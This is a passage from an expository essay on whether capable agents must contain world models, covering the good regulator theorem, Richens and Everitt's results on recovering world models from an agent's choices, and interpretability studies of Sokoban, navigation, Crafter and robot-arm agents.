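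If the price is always 50 cents, the program should buy after a forecast of 0.6 or 0.9 and refuse after 0.1 or 0.4. It needs to store only one bit, which could be whether to buy. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 affects how much it can expect to win, 10 cents or 40, but not what it should do. A regulator can therefore safely discard information that affects the outcome, as long as that information doesn't affect its choice.

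Things change if the price may be 25, 50 or 75 cents and the program doesn't know which until the evening.

| Forecast | Ticket at 25 cents | Ticket at 50 cents | Ticket at 75 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0.4 | buy | refuse | refuse |
| 0.6 | buy | buy | refuse |
| 0.9 | buy | buy | buy |

No two rows are the same, so the program has to distinguish all four forecasts, which takes two bits of memory. Without the 50-cent ticket, the rows for 0.4 and 0.6 would match, and three memory values would be enough.

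The program should still forget anything that doesn't affect the probability of rain, such as which source the forecast came from.

Economists compare sources of information in a similar way. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* defines one signal as at least as informative as another if every decision maker who reasons by Bayes' rule can do at least as well with it. Equivalently, someone could produce the other signal by adding randomness to the first. A memory that merges 0.4 and 0.6 is less informative than the forecast, but the merging would not affect the results of a program that only saw 50-cent tickets at forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. Wentworth's fourth condition guarantees that, for every such loss of information, some task exposes it. This is easy to arrange for a question with two answers, such as whether it will rain, because tickets priced at every whole number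 of cents would separate any two forecasts more than 0.01 apart.

### What the memory is free to look like

The theorem determines which data the regulator must store differently, but not how it stores them. The betting program could record the four forecasts as 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, as the letters a to d, or as four colours in any order, so the records need not resemble the chances of rain they represent. Wentworth calls this a remaining degree of freedom in how to encode the posterior, but still describes the memory as storing "exactly the posterior".

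That wording is a bit strong. Someone who found the word "green" in the program's memory couldn't work out the probability of rain without also knowing how the program responds to each ticket. If it buys at 25 cents and refuses at 50 and 75, and it always bets correctly, the probability must be between 0.25 and 0.5. But the program would behave the same way if the forecast had been 0.3 instead of 0.4. So the memory distinguishes the posteriors that can occur, but the exact numbers may not appear anywhere in the program.

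The regulator doesn't have to calculate anything with its memory either. The betting program could look up its answer in a table with twelve entries, one for each combination of memory and price. It would still have a model in the sense that it stores information equivalent to the posterior, which is more than a heater with a single wire has, but not in Craik's sense, because it never works out what would happen if it bought or refused.

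Still, the theorem comes closer than the 1970 one to describing a regulator's internal structure. The belief an observer assigns to a thermostat may depend on which regulating set the observer picks. Here, the tasks and the limits on storage determine how the regulator groups forecasts in memory, and anyone who examined the program could check that grouping.

### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

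One reader of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* tried to apply it to neural networks and concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". The reader argued that training strengthens the parts of a network that happen to make nearly optimal decisions. If information arrives before the network needs it, those parts must include something that compresses and stores it. As training continues, this component should come to hold all the information that has mattered to performance so far, and nothing else. Wentworth thought the outline was basically correct, but warned that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully deciding what to count as the system, the regulator and the two rounds of input.

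One way to do this is to treat training as the first stage. The training data are X, the network's final weights are the memory M, and a new image to classify is Y. The network can't go back to the training data when it classifies the new image, so anything it needs from them must be in the weights. The image has to be new because otherwise the weights could just contain a list of answers. Another way is to look at what a trained network retains from early in a conversation or game until it has to act.

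Neither version meets the conditions exactly. Trained networks rarely make the best decision every time, and the theorem's conclusion can fail if a regulator is even slightly worse than optimal. The betting program shows how little such a regulator might lose. Suppose the three ticket prices are equally common, and the program can store only one, two or three memory values but groups the forecasts in the best way.

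| Memory values | Forecasts the program can't tell apart | Average winnings per evening | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | 8.3 cents | 56% |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 | 12.9 cents | 86% |
| 3 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 14.2 cents | 94% |
| 4 | none | 15 cents | 100% |

A program that earns 94% of the maximum may have no record of whether rain was more likely than not. If an extra memory value cost even a cent per evening, the program would net more with three values than with four. Very good performance therefore does not show that a program stores the whole posterior. Later theorems allow for imperfect performance, but their conclusions are less exact.

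The assumption that memory is scarce is also doubtful. A network with plenty of spare capacity can memorise individual training examples, and ordinary training doesn't force it to discard every useless detail. Without this assumption, different posteriors must still lead to different memories, but the same posterior may lead to many different ones. A regulator could then satisfy the theorem by keeping all its data. For example, a betting program could save every morning's weather forecast. The posterior could be computed from the saved forecasts, but people wouldn't normally call them a model of the weather.

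How much this matters depends on the kind of network. A recurrent network faces something like Wentworth's bottleneck because it carries a state of fixed size from one step to the next. A language model with access to the whole conversation doesn't need to summarise the beginning before the user asks a later question.

It is harder to judge whether the tasks are varied enough. The reader sensibly weakened the claim, admitting that a training set might not be diverse enough for every difference between posteriors to call for different behaviour, and suggesting that a network would store the aspects of the world its training had made relevant. For rain, three tickets were enough to separate four forecasts. But a description of the weather with only twenty yes-or-no features has more than a million possible states, and an exact posterior over them would need about a million numbers. No realistic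 training set will make all those numbers matter, and a network of ordinary size couldn't store them for every situation it meets, so most networks must get by with much less than the full posterior.

The theorem gives a reason to expect that a network will store more about its surroundings when its memory is limited and its future tasks are unpredictable. It gives much less reason to expect this of a network trained on a single fixed task, even one that performs the task perfectly. The theorem doesn't show that a network uses a model, because a memory that works as a lookup table also satisfies it.

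### The agent-like structure problem

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth has since described a stronger theorem he hopes can be proved. It would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa, who had formulated the problem this way, offered $5,000 to anyone who could state the theorem precisely and prove it before Wentworth did.

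Both terms have fairly demanding meanings here. A search process takes in any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it, though it need not list every action and compare the results. A world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Each must be a distinct part of the system that exchanges information with the rest only through these inputs and outputs. Wentworth gives no credit for results showing only that a system behaves as if it had such parts, and cites the good regulator theorem as an example. The betting program's lookup table would not qualify either, though its memory contains the information a model of the weather would need.

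Commenters looked for systems that steer the world without either part. One suggested a virus that makes a large population cough, and a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses a newly discovered flaw to take over other computers. Another replied that neither is robust, since people develop immunity and vaccines, and engineers repair the flaw. A system that could find a new flaw after each repair would be much more likely to need a model. Natural selection was harder to dismiss because it adapts to changing conditions over many generations, but it isn't clear which part of it would be the world model.

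A reader raised a different objection, describing an agent that never forms an overall picture of the world. The agent starts with a rough plan and generates many possible models at random. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one in proportion to its score, then repeats the process with new models. Its plan ends up as good as that of an agent that worked out its beliefs first, although its memory never contains those beliefs. The example shows that good performance alone can't establish that modelling and planning are separate parts. It doesn't contradict Wentworth's 2021 theorem, because the agent has to keep all its evidence to score each new batch of models, so its memory isn't as small as possible.

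The reader granted that this agent would generally need more computation than one with a separate model, and suggested that someone might prove that the most efficient agents need a separate model. Another of the reader's examples makes this plausible. Suppose a computer sends out simple robots to gather some resource, and each day makes more copies of those that gathered the most. This works, but slowly, and nothing in the computer is obviously a world model. To speed it up, an engineer might use video from the robots to train a program that predicts how well a new design will do, then search for designs that the program predicts will do well. The computer now has a world model and a search process, which the engineer added only to save time.

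## Recovering a world model from a competent agent's choices

Wentworth's theorem is about what a regulator stores, so checking it requires looking inside the regulator. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, researchers at Google DeepMind, instead asked what an outsider could learn from an agent's choices alone. If someone can work out how an environment behaves by watching a competent agent choose, then whatever produces those choices must contain that information in some form. This argument assumes that the agent is good at a great many things, but it doesn't assume that memory is scarce, and it applies whatever the agent is made of.

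### Agents that cope when causes change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned a causal model if it still performs well after someone changes how its environment works. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, so it predicts what would happen if someone changed one of them. Ordinary records often aren't enough to tell which variable affects which. For example, a factory's records might show that machines overheat and their belts slip on the same days, but overheating could loosen the belts, or slipping belts could heat the machines through friction.

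Suppose an agent has to guess whether a machine's belt is slipping, and it always knows what the engineers have done to the machines. On machines with coolers that prevent overheating, 10% of belts slip. An outsider who doesn't know this figure can work it out from the agent's guesses. The outsider describes a factory where engineers have greased a fraction q of the belts, which always makes them slip, and have fitted coolers to the other machines. A belt there slips with probability q + 0.1(1 − q), which reaches one half at q = 4/9. A good agent switches its guess from "not slipping" to "slipping" as q passes 4/9, and this switching point reveals the 10%. The outsider can then do the same with heaters instead of coolers. If belts slip more often on heated machines than on cooled ones, overheating causes slipping. If slipping caused overheating but not the reverse, heaters and coolers would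 make no difference to the belts.

The general proof works the same way, by mixing interventions and finding the mixtures at which the agent's best choice changes. For almost all decision tasks of this kind, an optimal agent's choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its success, including variables it can't see. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that makes the payoff more erratic without changing its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to its regret, and the recovered model may lack weak causal links. Conversely, anyone who has the full causal model can work out the best choice after any of these interventions.

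This standard of competence is demanding because the agent must choose well after changes to any variable that matters, alone or in combination, without practice. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge each patient's risk without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A doctor who copes with only a few familiar changes may know much less about these causes.

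The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, as when a guess about a belt doesn't change the belt. It therefore leaves out regulators, whose job is to affect their environment. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to regulators, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation".

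### Betting on ten tries

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved a theorem about agents that do act on their environment. In this theorem the environment stays the same and the goals vary. (The paper now has the title *General agents contain world models*.)

Suppose that running the heater for five minutes has a 0.3 chance of making a cool room warm. An outsider who doesn't know this chance can give an agent a goal and watch its first action. To achieve the goal, the agent must either press a blue button and then have at most k of ten tries succeed, or press a red button and then have more than k succeed. In each try, the agent runs the heater while the room is cool, and the try succeeds if the room is warm five minutes later. Between tries the agent has to get the room cool again, but it can take as long as it likes. Nothing it does after pressing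 a button changes the chance that a try succeeds, so its choice of button is a bet on whether more than k tries will succeed. Any two of the agent's ordinary actions can serve as the buttons.

| k | Chance that at most k succeed | Chance that more than k succeed | Better bet | Relative loss from the worse bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more than k | 97% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k | 82% |
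| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than k | 38% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k | 46% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k | 82% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | at most k | 95% |

A good agent switches from red to blue at k = 3. The outsider subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of tries, which gives (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25. Nayebi's estimator also works for agents that choose at random. It sums the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" over all k, subtracts a half and divides by the number of tries. Here the sum is 3, so the estimate is again 0.25.

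The true chance is 0.3, so the estimate is a bit low. But a good agent would switch at k = 3 for any chance between about 0.26 and 0.355, so ten tries can't give a much more precise estimate. With 1,000 tries, the agent would switch at k = 300, and the estimate would be 0.2995.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its chance of success is always within 35% of the best possible, it has to place every bet in the table correctly, because even the least harmful mistake would put it 38% below the best. If it may fall 40% short, it can bet wrongly at k = 2, and the outsider's estimate would then be 0.15.

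### The 2025 theorem

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and an agent that always sees which state it is in. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions. A world model in this setting is an estimate of the chance p that action r in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of r, s and s′.

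The agent's goals consist of subgoals that it must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may require several subgoals in order, and may allow a choice of sequences. A cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, so the robot's goal has depth three. A bet on ten tries has depth 21, because the first action is one subgoal and each try adds two.

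The agent also has a maximum failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. It must never choose at random. The theorem then states that the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ of every p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.3 and an optimal agent, this limits the error to 0.145 with ten tries and 0.0145 with 1,000. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the limit with 1,000 tries is still only about 0.046. When failures are rare and goals are deep, a finer calculation gives an error with one term proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n.

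To recover the whole model, the outsider raises k until the agent changes its bet, and repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions, and it uses only the agent's first actions.

This method may miss rare events. If p is below about 0.067, an optimal agent with ten tries bets on "at most k" for every k, so it need not distinguish a 5% chance from an impossibility.

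Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have learned a world model. They present this as a reply to Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots to use the world as its own model. Brooks's robot Herbert isn't a counterexample, because it had one job and couldn't have pursued the theorem's goals. The theorem also requires the agent to bet with its first action. An agent that could run the heater a hundred times before pressing a button could start without knowing the chance and learn it from those runs.

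### Agents that look one step ahead

Some agents need no model even by this definition. Suppose an agent's goals all concern the next step, such as having the room warm or hot in five minutes. For each goal, it needs to know only which action is best. It would run the heater whether that raised the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9 or from 0.01 to 0.02, so an observer can't work out these probabilities from its choice.

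Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can't bound any individual p from such choices. They consider environments in which every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, and none can rule out any value of p. The choices may still show how the probabilities compare with each other, which is the kind of information that Harwood and colleagues counted in bits.

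Nayebi relates this to the 1970 good regulator theorem because a constant response can be enough for immediate control but fail at a task that takes several coordinated steps.

### An experiment with agents that had models

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. They then recovered a model from each agent's choices, using a simpler set of bets than the proof's. The table gives some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities.

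| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error at every depth, but using goals deeper than 50 hardly reduced it further. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. An agent that spreads 10,000 steps over 100 state-action pairs observes each pair about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

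All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their maximum failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked fairly well, which suggests that good average performance may be enough for it to work.

However, each of these agents was designed to build an explicit model of the environment from its experience and consult it before every bet. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model that an agent already has, not whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

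### Average performance and random choices

Nayebi replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret, and lets the agent choose at random. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w. Its regret on that bet is

w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

At k = 2 in the table of bets, m is about 0.117, so an agent that always picks the worse side has a regret of 38%. A wrong bet adds little regret when the two sides are nearly equal and a lot when they aren't. An agent with low average regret can therefore make many mistakes only on bets that are close to coin flips, and when there are many tries, only a small share of the values of k give such bets.

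To turn this into a limit on the error, someone analysing the agent picks a margin γ below one half and treats bets with m below γ as close. If there are N tries and the average regret is δ̄, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√N + δ̄/c,

plus terms of order 1/N, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The part with t allows for mistakes on close bets, and the part with c allows for mistakes on the others. With 1,000 tries, an average regret of 0.02 and a margin of 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67. The limit is then 0.055 + 0.030, or about 0.085.

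That is less impressive in a large environment, because the probabilities of all the possible next states add up to 1. With 50 states, the average p is only 0.02, so guessing that every p is zero gives an average error of 0.02 without looking at the agent. An agent that knew nothing, moved at random and always bet on "at most k" would also have an average regret below 0.02, because that bet is right for nearly every transition. The 2025 theorem excludes this agent because it fails badly on the transitions that do happen. Nayebi excludes similar agents in the results for hidden states by requiring that each side be clearly more likely to win in a fair share of the bets.

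*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices, but it still limits the failure rate for every goal and requires that limit to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for every bet would win half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance. Its failure rate would therefore never exceed one half, although its choices would reveal nothing. So the claim that even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have an accurate model depends on the agent never choosing at random.

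Cifuentes also shows that an outsider can estimate p with much simpler bets, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If p is 0.3, a good agent prefers betting on one success to betting on four failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.24. But it prefers betting on three failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.34, to betting on one success. From these two choices, the outsider can infer that p is between about 0.276 and 0.318. For an agent that doesn't choose at random, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n as the runs get longer, which is faster than the 2025 bound.

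### Agents that see only part of the world

When an agent can't see the whole state, its bets may not depend on any single transition. Nayebi therefore considers bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. If the agent bets only for or against an event, an outsider learns only whether the event is more likely than not. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the events have different probabilities but the right side of every such bet is the same.

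The solution is to offer a lottery with known odds as the alternative. Suppose there is a 0.62 chance that a thermometer will read below 18 °C in ten minutes. The outsider gives the agent ten choices, each between betting on this event and entering a different lottery. The lotteries have winning chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A good agent prefers the event in the first six cases, so the outsider estimates its chance as 6/10. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.005, the bound is 0.0125, or a typical error of about 0.11.

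This method works even for events one step ahead, so an agent can reveal a probability without performing a long task. The method needs a range of known chances to compare the probability with. Tickets at different prices served the same purpose for Wentworth's regulator, and repeated tries provide the range in the 2025 theorem.

Nayebi also proves that an agent with low regret on bets like the following must remember past events that change the odds. Suppose the thermometer reads 20 °C on two evenings. On one, someone has just opened a window, and the chance of a reading below 18 °C in ten minutes is 0.8. On the other, the window has stayed shut, and the chance is 0.2. If the agent's memory is the same on both evenings, it bets the same way on both, and its regret averages 0.375. To keep its regret low, it has to remember whether the window was opened. This result resembles Wentworth's,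 but it allows for imperfect agents and doesn't require the memory to be compact.

In a more speculative extension, Nayebi considers tasks that come from several regimes. If a change of regime reverses the right bet, the agent's memory has to track the regime. Nayebi likens the variables that do this to emotions, but only in that both persist and influence behaviour across many tasks.

### What would have happened otherwise

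A model recovered from bets can predict an action's results, but it may not answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Nayebi shows this with two models, which can be pictured as machines. Each machine has a lamp and two buttons, 0 and 1, and tosses a hidden fair coin before every press. In one machine, the lamp lights if the coin lands heads, whichever button the agent presses. In the other, button 0 works the same way, but button 1 lights the lamp if the coin lands tails.

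On both machines, each button lights the lamp half the time. An optimal agent would place the same bets on either machine, so an outsider can't tell from its choices which one it has. If the agent presses button 0 and the lamp lights, the coin landed heads. If it had pressed button 1 instead, the lamp would have lit on the first machine and stayed dark on the second.

The recovered model can also leave out causes that act within a single step. If overheating and belt slipping always begin in the same step, the transition probabilities may not show which causes which. An agent can pursue any goal in that factory without knowing the direction of cause, but it would need to know it to cope when engineers fit coolers. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

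### Are the goals questions in disguise?

Harwood and colleagues object that success at these bets is "equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities", and that the goals feel unnatural. If an agent can win only by knowing p, assuming that it wins comes close to assuming that it knows p.

Cifuentes provides the best evidence for this objection. While extending the theorem to hidden states, Cifuentes noticed that an agent can do as well as possible by placing the right bet and then moving at random, since random moves will eventually bring it back for each try. The agent needs to know p and some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to plan or know where it is, and it may achieve its goal without noticing. Cifuentes suspects that the theorem might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It does fail if the goals depend only on what the agent observes and every state looks the same,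 because an optimal agent then has no use for the hidden probabilities.

Richens and colleagues have a partial answer. Their proof uses only a small set of goals, and they think many other sets would also work. They also argue that it is better to assume competence than a world model, because people can measure competence. And some ordinary tasks involve either-or choices, as in their example of a maintenance robot that can repair a machine itself or look for an engineer.

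Suppose the repair takes five steps that each work 90% of the time, and the robot has an even chance of finding an engineer. The repair succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so the robot should attempt it. This choice depends on the probabilities, but an outsider could learn from it only that one overall chance is higher than the other. To recover every p, the outsider would have to watch the robot choose between thousands of carefully graded alternatives, which ordinary maintenance work is unlikely to provide.

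Theorems about more natural tasks have weaker conclusions. Harwood and colleagues require an agent to be good at earning only one kind of reward, and they recover which action is best in each state. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, consider robots that can follow instructions such as "pick up the red block" whatever their larger task is. They prove that such an agent must have a partial world model, which covers the actions likely to work in a given situation. The model might predict what happens when the robot grasps a block within reach, but not when it grasps at one across the room. In their tests with a robot arm and blocks on a table, a partial model led to higher rewards than a full one because it left fewer actions to search through.

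The 2025 theorem therefore shows that an agent that is good at these bets encodes the odds in its choices. It does not show that generally capable agents are good at them. A darts player who hits a small target three times in ten might bet sensibly on the next ten throws but have little idea whether to bet on more than 310 hits in 1,000. That player would fail the theorem's test for deep goals because of how they bet, which does not affect their skill at darts.

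### The policy and what computes it

The theorems also apply only to the agent's policy, not to how the agent arrives at its choices. In the 20-state environment, an agent could bet on ten tries without ever simulating the environment or making a plan. It could look up its bet in a table with 22,000 entries, one for each combination of the 2,000 possible transitions and eleven values of k, and then move at random until it had finished.

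The table would still encode a world model fairly plainly. Someone could estimate each transition's probability by counting the entries for it that read "more than k". The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the agent uses a model than against the claim that it contains one.

Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, and they leave open what the agent knows about its environment. They add that a neural network's choices depend on its internal activity, so that activity must also contain the information. Their procedure doesn't require access to the internal activity, so outsiders can use it even when a developer keeps a network's workings private.

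Researchers with access to a network's internals often alter part of its activity and check whether its choices change as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that treating such a change as proof of a world model risks circular reasoning. That inference assumes that the agent will choose sensibly after an intervention, and according to the 2024 theorem, an agent that always does so already has a causal model.

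The procedure is also limited to recovering how the environment really behaves. An agent with false beliefs will lose bets and no longer meet the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues point out that the mathematics works equally well for an agent whose choices merely make sense given its own model of the environment, in which case the procedure recovers that model, right or wrong. This might reveal the agent's mistakes, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

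## What trained agents contain, and whether it is knowledge

A planner and a table of stored answers can make exactly the same choices, so nobody can tell them apart by watching choices alone. Researchers who have the trained neural network can also examine its activations, the numbers its units produce whenever it runs. They can record these numbers, or change them and see what the agent does next. This may reveal knowledge that doesn't show in the agent's choices. For example, an agent could have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that studying activations may then succeed where its own procedure fails.

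Three tests help to judge whether something inside an agent represents the world:

- Decoding: a simple formula can read the state of the world from the agent's activations. The usual formula is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights researchers fit to examples.
- Editing: if researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different state, the agent acts as if the world were in that state.
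- Transfer: what the agent has learned still works on tasks it never met in training.

Decoding proves little by itself, because a network's later layers may not use the activations that the probe reads. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* describes stronger evidence from a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of the network's units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that unit at one, the network wrote favourable text, and when they held it at zero, it wrote unfavourable text.

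### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence from an agent that acts comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone in 250 million moves. It had no built-in component for predicting what a move would do. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and the network updates this memory three times before every move.

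Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more levels if they get extra time before moving. This could be due to planning or to something that merely resembles it, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans in the network's activations. For each square, they tried to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction, and whether the agent would step onto it, and from where. A linear probe with only 160 weights could predict either one from the activations for that square, much better than a probe given the board itself. The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan became more accurate with the extra updates, as expected if the network is still computing a route.

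For the editing test, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the long route to that route's first square. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random directions.

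| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe directions | Agent's own route: random directions | Route of a box: probe directions | Route of a box: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well in some cases, and their results varied a lot between attempts, so the figure for boxes in layer 1 is weak evidence. The results for layer 3 are hard to explain unless the agent follows the plan that the probe decodes.

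Bush and colleagues show examples of plans forming on boards with extra boxes, on boards where walls appear partway through, and even on boards without the figure that the network controls. These are all still Sokoban boards, and a few examples are weaker evidence of transfer than a success rate would be.

A plan is also not quite a world model. The decoded directions show what the agent will do, but the fact that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right has to come from elsewhere in the network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found part of this information in the weights of a similar agent. The network starts a route at a box or a target, and its weights extend the route one square at a time. When the route runs into a wall, a negative value travels back along it and erases the last few steps, leaving room for another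 route. The weights therefore encode where a box ends up after each kind of push.

This agent's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 that hold future moves. Wiping what those 59 had stored from earlier steps lowered the agent's solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. When the number of channels was made equal by wiping a random 37 of the 59, the rate still fell by 41.3%. The researchers also used what they had learned about the weights to help the agent solve a larger board. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 board after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. This is better evidence for their explanation than for the agent's own ability, since the agent needed the change to solve the board.

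A network can learn a usable model of its small environment from rewards alone. Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well, because the network's memory is a grid like the board and each push affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Maps in the memory of blind navigators

An older experiment shows how much depends on the training. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to reach given coordinates in virtual copies of real houses. The agents could sense only how far they had moved and turned, but they reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never been in, mostly by following walls. Without memory, they almost always failed.

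The researchers trained a second network to draw the floor plan near the agent's path from the agent's final memory. Its drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it worked from the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. The map is rough, but the difference shows that training added some information about the floor plan to the agent's memory.

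They then copied an agent's final memory into another agent and sent that one on the same trip. The second agent's paths were 85% as efficient as the shortest route, against 63% for the original agent. Similar agents that started with a blank memory scored 13 points lower than those given the copy, so the memory explains a large part of the gain, but not all of it. The second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never visited, and did equally well on the trip back, so the memory can't just be a list of turns.

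Because the second agent had trained with such memories, the transplant shows that the memory contains the layout but gives much less evidence about whether the first agent uses it. A proper editing test would add a wall to the map in the first agent's memory and check whether that agent walked around it.

Two further results matter more for what success implies. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised paths, succeeding on every trip there and on none in new houses. They also found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that a map appears only when the task has no easier solution. Rodney Brooks would probably have predicted this, since an agent that can see the room has less need to remember it. The blind agents' memories also dropped detours that had led nowhere, roughly as Wentworth's theorem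 would suggest for a limited memory.

### Good rules, poor play

Knowledge can also be present in an agent that performs badly. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements that each earn a reward once. They studied its value function, the network that estimates future reward, by editing the game state the network received rather than its activations.

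A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. If the network had learned only that diamonds are associated with reward, adding a diamond would raise its estimate whether or not the agent had the pickaxe. The researchers compared the four combinations of diamond and pickaxe, and in 95.6% of cases the estimate was highest when both were present. The figure was 87.7% for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, compared with 25% for guessing.

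Other estimates rest on a cruder rule that a full inventory means most of the rewards are gone. Giving the agent late-game tools lowered the estimate at both early and late stages in 89.1% of the pairs tested. The rule normally works because an agent with an iron pickaxe has usually collected most of the achievements, but it would fail if someone had simply given the agent the tools.

The agent collected a diamond in only 35% of games, although its value function reflected the rule about diamonds. It ended 69% of games by walking into lava. This doesn't show that it didn't know what lava does, because lava ended the game without any penalty, while starving reduced its reward. When the researchers added a penalty for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava. An agent's performance, whether good or poor, is therefore not a reliable guide to what it knows.

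Judged by the three tests, this study shows that the value function responds correctly to altered scenes. It doesn't locate the rule inside the network or establish that the part of the agent that chooses actions also has the rule.

### Robots that reach for where things used to be

Robot controllers are the clearest case of success without much of a model. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, several of these models succeed more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects, and the success rates of some of these models fell to zero. The arm reached for the place where the object had been in training. When the researchers removed the object, the gripper still closed where it would have been, and when the instruction was gibberish, the arm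 made its usual movement. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that a model told to pick up tomato sauce reached for the butter instead, as in its original task.

One of the models Zhou and colleagues tested is OpenVLA. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) had concluded in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* that it contains a world model. They fitted probes to its activations on LIBERO tasks, and these predicted how the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps better than probes that saw only the network's initial encoding of the images.

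Both findings can be right. The activations must encode the arm's next movement, which accounts for much of what changes on camera. A probe can therefore predict the change even if the network has computed only the movement and not its consequences. The layouts in LIBERO also hardly vary, so a memorised movement has nearly the same result each time. OpenVLA passes the decoding test here but fails the transfer test, and the transfer result should count for more.

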